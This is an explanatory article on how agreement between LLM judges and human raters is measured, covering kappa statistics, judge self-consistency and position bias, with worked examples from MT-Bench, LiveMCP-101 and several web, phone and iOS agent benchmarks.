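# Agreement between LLM judges and human raters, and how consistently LLM judges agree with themselves

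## How agreement between an AI judge and human raters is measured

An AI judge is a large language model prompted to score, label or compare the output of an AI system. Developers use judges when a simple program cannot check the output. For example, a summary or a piece of advice has no single right wording to match against, and human raters are slow and expensive. According to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), companies were running judges in hundreds of documented production systems by 2026.

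AI judges make mistakes, so trust in them usually rests on a comparison with human raters. The judge and the raters assess the same items, and the share of items on which their verdicts match is called raw agreement. Other coefficients correct or refine this measure, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same judge.

### What a judge assesses

Judge prompts come in three formats. In the pass-or-fail format, the judge picks one of two labels, for instance whether or not a summary is faithful to the article. In the scoring format, it gives a number on a scale, such as 1 to 10. In the pairwise format, it sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, usually with a tie as a third option. Researchers can add a reference answer to any of these for the judge to compare against. The format affects how an agreement figure should be interpreted. Two raters who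 guess will often match on a pass-or-fail label. Careful raters using a ten-point scale may seldom pick the same number, even if their scores are close on every item.

Agents are language models that carry out a task over several steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a database. They can be judged on their results or on the steps they took. For example, a shop's customer-service agent that is asked to cancel and refund an order might look up the order, cancel it, issue the refund and write to the customer. Result evaluation means judging only the final answer or end state, such as whether the right order was cancelled and the right sum refunded. Trajectory evaluation means judging the record of steps, tool calls and observations that led to that result.

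Suppose the shop's rules require an identity check before any refund, and the agent skips it. If the customer was genuine and the money arrived, the result passes but the trajectory fails. The agent may also do everything correctly and still fail to deliver the refund because the payment service is down. A judge that agrees with people about results may not agree with them about trajectories, which are longer to read and where people themselves may disagree about whether a detour was an error.

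### MT-Bench and the custom of raw agreement

The custom of validating a judge by raw agreement comes largely from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Chat assistants had improved quickly, and the multiple-choice tests of the time hardly distinguished the assistants people liked from the base models they were built on. Several groups had already tried using language models in place of human raters, but nobody had studied the idea systematically.

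Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. Each question has a follow-up that builds on the first answer. Six models, ranging from the untuned LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, answered all of them. 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes, while GPT-4 judged all the pairs under similar instructions. This is result evaluation, since the raters saw only the answers and no record of steps.

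Zheng and colleagues measured agreement as the probability that two randomly chosen raters, one AI and one human, cast the same vote on a randomly chosen question. They reported it both with and without ties.

| Who is compared | Turn 1, ties excluded | Turn 1, ties included | Turn 2, ties excluded | Turn 2, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 choosing between two answers, and a person | 85% | 66% | 85% | 66% |
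| GPT-4 scoring each answer separately, and a person | 85% | 60% | 84% | 59% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% | 82% | 67% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% | 50% | 33% |

In the headline result, which excluded ties, GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. In a second dataset from the same work, GPT-4's agreement with 3,000 votes by members of the public on the Chatbot Arena website was 87% without ties and 64% with them. Norman and colleagues find that raw agreement is still the headline figure in the established benchmarks for judges and in several recent successors. Their own raw agreement figures also exclude items that people called a tie.

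GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, in opposite orders. Zheng and colleagues counted a preference only if it chose the same answer both times, and otherwise recorded a tie. The 85% figure excludes ties, so it leaves out every pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict with the order, along with the pairs on which GPT-4 or the person saw no difference. On the first turn, excluding ties left 859 of 1,343 comparisons between a GPT-4 verdict and a human vote, or 64%.

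The human baseline is how often human raters agree with one another on the same items. The baseline in the table compares pairs of individuals, and Zheng and colleagues point out that this can make people look worse than the judge. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement on that question is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so it scores two thirds.

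For this reason they also built a pooled label, a single reference label made from several human ratings, here by majority vote. On the first turn, an individual voter matched the majority 81% of the time with ties included and 90% without. No set of verdicts could have agreed with these voters more often than that. GPT-4's 66% and 85% compare well with the agreement between two people but are below this maximum, especially with ties included.

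Measured agreement also depends on the test set, and any judge will score higher if many of the pairs are unevenly matched. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% when the two models being compared were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two raters will agree on some items by luck. How many depends on how often each of them uses each label, which raw agreement ignores. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

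kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their own label frequencies. The numerator is how far the raw agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the most it could exceed chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level, and negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance.

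For pass-or-fail labels, p_e is the probability that both raters pass an item by chance plus the probability that both fail it by chance. If a judge and a person each pass half of 200 items and agree on 85% of them, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. The same raw agreement gives other values of kappa at other pass rates.

| Share of items each rater passes | p_e | Kappa | Of the items the person failed, how many the judge failed too |
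|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 85 of 100 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 0.64 | 45 of 60 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.17 | 5 of 20 |

In the bottom row, the judge misses three quarters of the failures, which are presumably what its user wanted it to catch. A judge that passed every item without reading it would reach 90% raw agreement on the same items, five points higher, but its kappa would be 0. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a more extreme example, in which both raters assign the same label to 95% of the items. Chance agreement is then 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 90.5%, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. Real agent data is sometimes nearly this skewed, with one label so rare that kappa is very low.

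One criticism of kappa is that its correction for chance assumes raters guess at random according to their label frequencies, when real raters mostly do not guess. Kappa also depends on those frequencies, so values from a dataset with many failures and one with few are hard to compare, even for the same judge. With only 20 failures in the sample, a few items can change kappa substantially. A reader can learn much more from kappa together with the raw agreement and label frequencies than from kappa alone.

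The original MT-Bench results did not include a kappa. Substituting the random-guessing rates from the first table for p_e gives a kappa of about 0.70 for GPT-4 on the first turn without ties and about 0.49 with them. These values are rough because the true p_e depends on how often each rater chose each option. They still show why a kappa that includes ties should not be compared directly with a raw agreement figure that excludes them, since the two cover different sets of items.

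Papers often describe kappa values in words, using the bands that Landis and Koch proposed in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Some use a stricter scale by McHugh. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a medical study of how clinicians read blood-flow recordings, applied both.

| Landis and Koch | Label | McHugh | Label |
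|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | poor | | |
| 0–0.20 | slight | | |
| 0.21–0.40 | fair | 0.21–0.39 | minimal |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate | 0.40–0.59 | weak |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial | 0.60–0.79 | moderate |
| 0.81–1.00 | almost perfect | 0.80–0.90 | strong |
| | | above 0.90 | almost perfect |

A kappa of 0.50 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale and "weak" on the other. The cutoffs are conventions, and Landis and Koch chose theirs by judgement, without data showing that a rater at 0.61 is good enough for any particular use. How much disagreement a user can accept depends on what the verdicts are for.

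### Scores on a scale

Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally. That makes it unsuitable for a scale of 1 to 5, where a judge that gives 4 when a person gives 5 has done better than one that gives 1. Quadratic-weighted kappa, a kappa for ordered scores, penalizes each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two scores, so a one-point gap has a penalty of 1 and a four-point gap has a penalty of 16. The coefficient is 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

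If a judge and a person score 100 items from 1 to 5, each use the five scores equally often, and match on 60 items, chance agreement is 0.20 and plain kappa is 0.50, however far apart their other 40 scores are. If those 40 all differ by one point, the average squared difference is 0.4, compared with 4 expected by chance, and the quadratically weighted kappa is 0.90. If the judge instead gives 1 to every item the person scored 5, and 5 to every item the person scored 1, the average squared difference is 6.4 and the weighted kappa drops to −0.60. A judge can therefore have a weighted kappa of 0.90 and still miss the exact score on 40% of items, which may be acceptable for ranking systems but not for a rule that releases only answers scored 5.

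Krippendorff's alpha covers cases that neither version of kappa handles, such as five raters, some of whom skipped items. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the average distance between ratings of the same item and D_e is the distance expected after shuffling all the ratings across items. The researcher picks a distance function to suit the scale. For plain labels, any mismatch counts as 1, and for ordered scores, a larger gap counts for more. Haldar and Hockenmaier use alpha to measure a judge's agreement both with people and with itself, and mention 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement.

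The intraclass correlation, which is related to these coefficients, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters or noise. Quadratic-weighted kappa estimates it, according to *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI from Stanford AIMS Lab. One form of the intraclass correlation ignores a constant gap between raters, and another counts the gap as disagreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise computing both, because a higher value for the first form reveals a systematic bias.

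An ordinary correlation such as Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship, not whether the scores agree. A judge that scores every answer exactly one point lower than a person does has a correlation of 1 with that person but a raw agreement of zero. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a milder hypothetical case on a scale from 0 to 1, in which a judge that is 0.3 points too harsh can correlate with people at 0.95 but have a kappa of only 0.45.

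Han and colleagues had 54 models score 1,994 answers against reference answers, and 36 of the models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of those also passed a second test, which compared the kappa between the judge and human raters with the kappa among the human raters themselves. Researchers outside AI also use correlation in place of a measure of agreement. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies* reviewed questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care and found that 18 of 29 studies with continuous scores relied on a correlation and did not compute an intraclass correlation.

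### When the same judge gives another verdict

The same coefficients can measure self-agreement, also called test-retest or intra-rater reliability, which is how well a judge's verdicts match when it judges the same item again under the same settings. A language model may well give a different verdict the second time, because it writes its output piece by piece and usually draws each piece at random from several likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature 0 the model takes the most likely candidate each time. Norman and colleagues, summarizing earlier tests, put the rate of identical verdicts above 95% at temperature 0 and as low as 70% at temperature 1.

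Different measures of self-agreement give different numbers for the same behaviour. Suppose a judge grades the same agent run ten times and passes it eight times. Its flip rate, the share of repeated verdicts on one item that differ from the judge's majority verdict, is 20%. Of the 45 possible pairs of verdicts, 29 agree, or 64%. A strict count of items on which all ten verdicts agree would exclude this one. Human raters are inconsistent too, but Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks contain no record of them judging the same item twice, so there is no human figure to compare with a judge's self-agreement.

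A plain rerun tests only whether a judge's verdict changes with the random draw. Researchers also test whether it changes when they reword the prompt or swap the order of the two answers. Swapping the order tests for position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because it is shown first or second. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which gave pairs of very similar answers, and asked three judges to compare each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%.

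GPT-4 chose whichever answer came first on 30.0% of the pairs and whichever came second on 5.0%. Noise without bias would make those shares roughly equal, so most of the inconsistency looks like position bias. Some of it may still be variation between reruns, but one run in each order isn't enough to separate the two. The test was deliberately hard. When GPT-4 compared answers by GPT-3.5 with those by the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its verdict was the same in both orders in 98.8% of cases.

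Rewording the prompt can change how often a judge gives the same verdict when the two answers swap places. When Zheng and colleagues shortened the prompt and removed its warning against position bias, GPT-4's consistency fell from 65.0% to 62.5%. Asking for a score for each answer instead of a choice between them lowered it to 51.2%, but raised GPT-3.5's consistency from 46.2% to 55.0%. These figures don't show how many individual verdicts differ between prompts, which would take a separate test.

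The remedy for a changed verdict depends on its cause. Taking the majority verdict from several runs reduces random noise. Repeating runs in the same order doesn't remove position bias, which can be detected only by swapping the answers. Norman and colleagues describe the extreme case of a judge that always prefers the first answer. Its self-agreement is perfect, but if the better answer comes first half the time, it agrees with people no more often than chance.

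A judge can become more consistent without agreeing more with people. When Zheng and colleagues added three examples of good judgments to the prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders 77.5% of the time, up from 65.0%. Its agreement with human raters on MT-Bench stayed about the same, and the researchers warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy".

An agreement figure from a single run does not show how consistently a judge agrees with itself. Suppose a judge matches the human label on 85 of 100 pass-or-fail items in each of two runs. If it made the same 15 errors both times, the runs are identical and more runs will not help. If the two sets of errors have no item in common, the runs disagree on 30 items. Inconsistency does limit how well a judge can agree with people, but a wide range of agreement is possible below that limit. Finding out how well agreement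 in one run predicts the results of the next therefore requires experiments in which the same judge rates the same items more than once.

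## LiveMCP-101: separate agreement figures for results and trajectories

LiveMCP-101 is a set of 101 tasks for testing agents that use tools. One LLM judge scored both the result and the trajectory of each attempt. Its scores agreed more closely with human experts' ratings for results than for trajectories.

### How the benchmark works

MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way to connect models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, such as a map service or a spreadsheet editor. For each task, the agent gets 15 servers with 76 to 125 tools in total, and no task needs more than six of the servers. The agent has up to 30 rounds to finish. One medium-difficulty task is to find the first five YouTube results for "AI-generated art tools", divide each video's views by its length in minutes, and put the figures in an Excel file.

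The right answer to a task like this changes from day to day, so each task comes with a validated plan instead of a stored answer. The plan lists the tools to call, in order, and their parameters. While the tested agent works on the task, a second agent carries out the plan, and its output becomes the reference answer. The plans average 5.4 tool calls, and the longest has 15.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is the judge. It gives a result score by comparing the agent's output with the reference answer, and a trajectory score by comparing the agent's sequence of tool calls with the reference sequence. Both scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5.

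| Score | Result | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same information as the reference, in any wording or format | Sound, efficient and complete, either the best route or a clearly valid alternative |
| 4 | Mostly correct, with minor omissions or small inaccuracies | Mostly correct, with noticeable but non-critical omissions or inefficiencies |
| 3 | About half correct | Some correct steps, but gaps or several questionable choices |
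| 2 | Only a small part correct | Few correct steps, or clearly wrong use of tools |
| 1 | Nothing correct or relevant | No correct or relevant steps |

The developers report a success rate, which is the share of tasks with a result score of 5. They also report an average result score and an average trajectory score, both calculated after rescaling the scores so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1. A result score of 4 therefore counts as 0.75 in the average but as a failure in the success rate. GPT-5, the best of the 18 models tested, had a success rate of 58.4% and an average result score of 73.0%.

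### Agreement with the experts

For the human study, the developers sampled 30 tasks, ten from each of three difficulty tiers, and chose six of the tested models: GPT-5, Claude-4.1-Opus, GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B. The full benchmark has 30 easy, 30 medium and 41 hard tasks, so hard tasks make up a slightly smaller share of the study than of the benchmark. Human experts scored the models' attempts blind, using the same rubric and prompts as the judge.

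For all six agents, quadratic-weighted kappa between the experts and GPT-4.1 was above 0.85 for results and above 0.78 for trajectories. On Landis and Koch's scale, the first figure is "almost perfect" and the second "substantial". LiveMCP-101 does not report how often the experts agreed with one another, so a trajectory kappa of 0.78 could be as high as two experts would reach on the same attempts, or well below it.

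The experts and the judge shared prompts, and the result prompt contains the reference answer, so both were presumably comparing each output with the same text. The kappas therefore show how similarly people and GPT-4.1 apply the rubric to a given reference, but they don't measure whether the reference is correct. For example, if a tool failed and the reference agent reported the wrong hotel price, the expert and the judge would both take points off an agent that found the right price, and they would still agree.

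The developers attribute the judge's consistency to the tasks. They argue that because the answers are objective and verifiable, the judge mainly has to ignore differences in formatting. This is a plausible reason for the high result kappa. If it is correct, we can infer little from the figure about judges of advice or essays, where there is no such answer.

However, the benchmark's scores suggest that the judge had to assess more than formatting. GPT-5 got a 5, worth one point, on 59 tasks, which accounts for 59 of the 73.75 points behind its average result score. The other 14.75 points must come from tasks scored 2, 3 or 4. Those scores are worth at most 0.75 points each, so there were at least 20 such tasks. There were at least 28 when GPT-4.1 was the tested agent. On all these tasks the judge had to decide how much of the answer was right.

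Careful raters could disagree about one failed attempt at the YouTube task. The only error the developers list is that the agent wrote 81,999.9999 views per minute for one video, 0.2% above the correct figure of 81,833.3333. Under its instructions, the judge can accept $118 in place of $120 for a room, but only because prices fluctuate, and this was a mistake in processing the data. One rater might give the file a 4 and another a 5, and only the 5 would count as a success.

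### Why agreement on trajectories is lower

A task with one right answer can have many acceptable trajectories. The validated plan for a near-identical version of the YouTube task has five tool calls. The agent in the failed attempt made six, because it created a separate worksheet before filling it in. A rater has to decide whether the extra call is an inefficiency, which would earn a score of 4, or part of a valid alternative, which would earn a 5.

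People can reasonably disagree about how much to penalize an agent for a mistake it noticed and fixed, and such decisions probably come up often. Raising the limit from 15 rounds to 25 improved the agents' success rates, even though no plan needs more than 15 calls. The developers conclude that agents often spend extra rounds recovering from errors or deliberating redundantly, including on tasks they go on to solve.

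The reference sequence may itself mislead some judges. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on 3,808 synthetic tool-calling tasks, with and without the correct sequence of calls in the prompt, and measured how closely their scores matched those of a scoring program used as the standard. When the judges saw the correct sequence, they matched the program worst on the order of the calls. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, did worse overall with the sequence than without it, by 1.5 and 3.9 percentage points respectively. Verma and colleagues conclude that these judges follow the reference too rigidly and penalize agents that do the same job in a different order.

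That explanation has two problems. The scoring program compares calls with the reference position by position, so it too marks down an equivalent sequence in another order. And in a control test on one agent's outputs, Gemini-2.5-Pro matched the program about as well when it was given a reference from an unrelated task. A judge that was carefully comparing the agent's calls with the reference should have done much worse. Perhaps seeing any reference makes this judge harsher. LiveMCP-101 tells the judge in its trajectory prompt that the agent need not match the reference exactly, but reports no test of whether the instruction works.

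Trajectory kappas could also be lower for a purely statistical reason. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) cites the long-standing observation that high reliability is hard to reach when the rated items are very alike. The judge in the earlier example, which was one point off on 40% of items, had a weighted kappa of 0.90 when both raters used all five scores equally often. If both use only 3, 4 and 5, equally often, the average squared difference expected by chance drops from 4 to 1.33, and kappa drops to 0.70. Agents that mostly take sensible steps could produce a similarly narrow range of trajectory scores even when their final answers range from useless to perfect. The developers don't report how the experts' scores were distributed, so we can't tell how much of the gap has this cause.

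### A high weighted kappa and a wrong success rate

Quadratic weighting treats the step from 4 to 5 as a small one. For the success rate, it is the only step that matters.

Suppose that human raters give fifteen of 30 results a 5 and the other fifteen a 1. The judge agrees with them except that it turns five of the 5s into 4s. Five disagreements of one point make the average squared difference 5/30, or 0.167. To find the difference expected by chance, pair the two sets of scores at random. The judge gave ten 5s, five 4s and fifteen 1s, so the possible mismatches are:

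- the human gives 5 and the judge 4, with probability 1/2 × 1/6 and a penalty of 1, which adds 0.083
- the human gives 5 and the judge 1, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 and a penalty of 16, which adds 4
- the human gives 1 and the judge 5, with probability 1/2 × 1/3 and a penalty of 16, which adds 2.667
- the human gives 1 and the judge 4, with probability 1/2 × 1/6 and a penalty of 9, which adds 0.75

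The total is 7.5, and quadratic-weighted kappa is 1 − 0.167/7.5 = 0.98. Yet the success rate has fallen from 50% to 33%. If results are counted only as success or failure, the judge and the humans agree on 25 of 30. Chance agreement is 0.50, so kappa is (0.833 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.67.

The table compares this with two other judges that also make only one-point errors. According to the humans, the success rate and the average result score are both 50%.

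| What the judge changes | Weighted kappa | Success rate | Average result score | Kappa on success or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of the 5s become 4s | 0.98 | 33% | 46% | 0.67 |
| All fifteen 5s become 4s | 0.92 | 0% | 38% | 0 |
| Five of the 1s become 2s | 0.98 | 50% | 54% | 1 |

The judge in the middle row never recognizes a success, but its weighted kappa is well above the 0.85 reported for LiveMCP-101. The other two have the same weighted kappa, although one misses a third of the successes and the other makes no error that affects the success rate. Nothing suggests that GPT-4.1 behaved like the middle judge, but these invented cases show that a weighted kappa is better evidence for the average result score than for the success rate, which most readers will use to compare agents.

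The same limitation affects automated essay grading, where quadratic-weighted kappa is the standard measure. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) warns that the measure's fixed penalty doesn't necessarily reflect what the steps of a rubric mean. The choice of weights can also change how good a result sounds. In *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of AI governance measures, two raters scored seven items on a four-point scale. They matched on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.74 with quadratic weights, 0.63 with linear weights (which make the penalty proportional to the distance between ratings), and 0.53 without weights. Landis and Koch's scale labels the first two values "substantial" and the third "moderate".

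LiveMCP-101 could have used its existing ratings to calculate a kappa for scores of 5 against all other scores. Another option is to avoid the five-point scale. The judge in *MCP-Atlas* (2026), another tool-use benchmark, checks the answer for each factual claim that a correct answer must contain.

### How much 30 tasks can show

Thirty tasks per agent is a small sample for estimating a kappa. *CBCT-Based Orthodontic Classification Using Commercial AI*, a study of AI readings of dental scans, checked whether its 59 cases were enough with the usual large-sample formula for the standard error of an unweighted kappa:

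SE = √( p_o(1 − p_o) / (n(1 − p_e)²) )

If a judge has a kappa of 0.85 on pass-or-fail verdicts, and both the judge and the human pass half the items, chance agreement is 0.50 and raw agreement is 0.925. With 30 items, the standard error is √(0.925 × 0.075 / (30 × 0.25)), or about 0.10. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 0.66 to kappa's maximum of 1. For a kappa of 0.78, the same calculation gives a standard error of 0.11 and an interval from 0.56 to 1.

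With balanced verdicts, each disagreement among 30 tasks lowers kappa by about 0.07, so two disagreements give 0.87 and three give 0.80. A gap the size of the one between 0.85 and 0.78 therefore amounts to disagreement on one more task.

A quadratic-weighted kappa has a different standard error, which depends on how the scores are distributed and how far apart the disagreeing scores are, so the pass-or-fail calculation is only a rough guide to the LiveMCP-101 figures. It may understate the error even for pass-or-fail verdicts, because it uses a normal approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in *Position* that error bars based on this approximation are usually too small when a model evaluation has fewer than a few hundred items. They studied benchmark scores, not kappas, but an interval that has to be cut off at 1 is a sign of the same problem.

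Estimating kappa precisely takes far more items. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, a guide for medical researchers, gives 784 as the number needed to estimate a balanced kappa of 0.70 to within 0.05. By the formula above, a kappa of 0.85 would need about 430, more than four times the number of tasks in LiveMCP-101. Few developers could pay experts to read that many trajectories, but they can at least report the uncertainty. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, another medical guide, recommends reporting a confidence interval with every agreement coefficient, but LiveMCP-101 reports its kappas without one.

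The six agents provide some extra support for a true result kappa above 0.85. If it were exactly 0.85 for each agent, about half of the six estimates should have fallen below 0.85, and none did. But all six estimates come from the same 30 tasks, so if those tasks happened to be unusually easy to judge, all six would be too high.

### Three judges and the three roles of GPT-4.1

The developers also had two other models judge the same six agents on all 101 tasks. The table shows the success rates each judge gave.

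| Agent tested | GPT-4.1 as judge | Claude-4-Sonnet as judge | Gemini-2.5-Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.4% | 57.4% | 58.4% |
| Claude-4.1-Opus | 41.6% | 40.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.6% | 35.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 27.7% | 27.7% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.8% | 20.8% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.8% | 18.8% | 19.8% |

One task is worth about one percentage point, so the judges' totals never differ by more than two tasks. All three judges rank the agents in the same order, and their average result scores for any one agent are within 2.2 points of each other. This is good evidence that the choice among these three judges hardly matters for finding the best agent. It also makes it unlikely that GPT-4.1 uses an unusual standard for a 5, although all three judges could still differ from human raters in the same way.

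Matching totals don't show that the judges agreed about individual tasks. GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro each gave a 5 to 59 of GPT-5's results. These could be the same 59 results, or the two sets could share as few as 17, in which case the judges disagreed on the other 84 tasks. The true number of disagreements is surely much closer to zero, but finding it would require a kappa or a count of matching verdicts, and LiveMCP-101 reports only averages and standard deviations. The comparison also omits trajectory scores, on which people agreed with the judge less.

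In LiveMCP-101, GPT-4.1 is the judge, the agent that produces the reference answers, and one of the 18 tested models. The comparison of judges shows no sign that they favour outputs resembling their own. GPT-4.1 gave itself the same success rate as Claude-4-Sonnet gave it, and a lower one than Gemini-2.5-Pro did. Claude-4-Sonnet rated Claude-4.1-Opus slightly lower than the other two judges did.

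The check can't rule out that the reference answers give GPT-4.1 an advantage, because all three judges use the same answers, which GPT-4.1 wrote. If GPT-4.1 tends to misread a certain kind of tool output, it may make the same mistake when producing the reference answer and when being tested, and every judge will count the two as matching. The validated plan limits this risk by fixing which tools the reference agent calls, but the agent still has to interpret what they return.

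The check also does not rule out self-preference in trajectory scores. Verma and colleagues found a possible case of it in GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model. When it judged the order of its own tool calls, its scores were biased by +0.172 in its own favour on a 0-to-1 scale, compared with at most +0.008 for other models' calls. They noticed this only after the fact and could not rerun the same version of the model to confirm it.

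### No rerun of the same judge

In its main text, LiveMCP-101 calls its comparison of different judges a test of "judge stability". This is different from self-agreement, because three judges can give nearly the same totals even if each would change some of its verdicts when asked again.

The appendix reports three independent runs for each of the six agents, with standard deviations in success rate of 1.0 to 1.9 percentage points. The success rates are multiples of one sixtieth, so these runs do not appear to cover all 101 tasks. The developers do not say that they kept the agents' outputs fixed and reran only the judge. If the agents redid the tasks each time, the standard deviations include variation from both the agents and the judge.

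Repeated runs of a whole benchmark can vary much more than this. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) ran the same setup 23 times on LiveMCPBench, a separate benchmark with a similar name, and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. This range again combines variation from the agent and the judge.

A success rate can stay steady even when many individual verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If a judge passes each of ten borderline results half the time, its total will typically be within one or two tasks of its average, even though any of those ten verdicts could change on a rerun. The high kappas with the experts make it unlikely that GPT-4.1 was this erratic on a large share of the tasks, but they don't rule out a fair amount of inconsistency. The developers could have measured it directly by having GPT-4.1 score the attempts from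 the human study a second time.

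## Judges of phone, web and coding agents

LiveMCP-101 checked its judge on 30 tasks per agent. Several other agent benchmarks have compared judges with people on a hundred or more runs, where a run is an agent's single attempt at a task. Some also report which way the judges erred. Most of these judges read all or part of the trajectory but judge only the result. A few also assess the trajectory, for instance whether the agent did something nobody had asked for.

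### Web agents

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, collected 1,302 trajectories from four agents on 351 tasks, ranging from shopping and forum posts to IT administration. Six researchers who work on web agents reviewed the screenshots, the actions and the agents' stated reasoning. They recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it got stuck repeating itself. A second annotator labelled one agent's runs on one of the five task sets, and agreed with the first annotator about success on 89.3% of those runs.

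Lù and colleagues then tested 12 LLM judges, along with the rule-based programs that the original benchmarks use to check for success. They don't report kappa. Their main measure is precision, the share of runs passed by the judge that the experts also passed. Recall is the share of runs passed by the experts that the judge also passed. The last column below is recall divided by precision, which equals the number of runs the judge passed for each run the experts passed.

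| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | Passes per expert pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based programs | 83.8% | 55.9% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, with a text version of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% | 1.19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with a text version of the final page | 64.3% | 89.8% | 1.40 |
| NNetNav, an earlier method that summarizes each page change | 52.5% | 82.4% | 1.57 |

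GPT-4o had the highest precision of the 12 judges, but three in ten of the runs it passed were failures. All 12 overestimated how often the agents succeeded. The rule-based programs underestimated it, because they can miss valid solutions their designers did not foresee. For agents that succeed on 30% of tasks according to the experts, the programs would report a success rate of 20% and NNetNav would report 47%.

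Precision is hard to compare across task sets because it depends on the share of runs that succeed. A judge that passes 80% of good runs and 20% of bad ones has a precision of 80% if half the runs are good, but only 31% if one in ten is. GPT-4o's precision was 94.6% on a set of basic office tasks and 63.0% on a harder set from the same software. Differences in the agents' success rates may explain some of that gap.

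### Phone agents

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) did a similar test on 931 runs by four agents in 59 Android apps. Nine graduate students labelled the runs, two to four per run. Pairs of students agreed on 88.4% of runs on average, and they settled disagreements by discussion. In the final labels, 53% of runs are successes.

Raw agreement with the final labels ranged from 76.4% to 90.9% across combinations of six judging methods and five models. Because the labels are nearly balanced, chance agreement is close to 50% however many runs a judge passes, so these figures correspond to kappas of about 0.53 and 0.82.

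The best combination, also one of the simplest, gave Gemini 3 Flash the task, the list of actions and 48 reduced screenshots sampled evenly from the run. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the same method reached 90.8%. A more elaborate method, which supplies every screenshot with the agent's taps marked on it, reached 90.6% and used about six times as many tokens. The 95% interval for the difference is −1.8 to +1.9 percentage points, so neither method is clearly better.

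Wang and colleagues also found that judges with higher raw agreement came closer to the human ranking of the agents, but judges with higher precision did not. A judge can achieve high precision by passing only the most obvious successes, and its pass counts may then be a poor guide to which agent is better. This evidence is modest, because the test had only four agents to rank. Lù and colleagues chose precision for a different use. They wanted judges to select successful runs as training data, where every failure included by mistake does harm.

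### Judging a whole run or one step at a time

iOSWorld is a benchmark of 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone with 26 apps, all filled with the data of one fictional user. Each task has a rubric of 4 to 13 criteria, such as finding a receipt or sending a message. Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026), in *iOSWorld*, compared two ways of judging the same runs. One judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, receives all the screenshots and actions together with the agent's final answer. The alternative makes a separate call for every step and asks which criteria are now satisfied. A criterion counts as met if any one of those calls says so.

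Four people labelled 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, covering 1,094 criteria. They judged about two thirds of the criteria to be met.

| | Whole-run judge | Step-by-step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa on task success | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Kappa on single criteria | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Criteria wrongly passed | 79 | 188 |
| Criteria wrongly failed | 69 | about 20 |
| Share of unmet criteria that the judge passed | 22% | 52% |

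The last two figures for the step-by-step judge follow from its raw agreement of 81% and the share of criteria that people passed. The judge passes nearly all the criteria that the agent met, and also about half of those it failed to meet.

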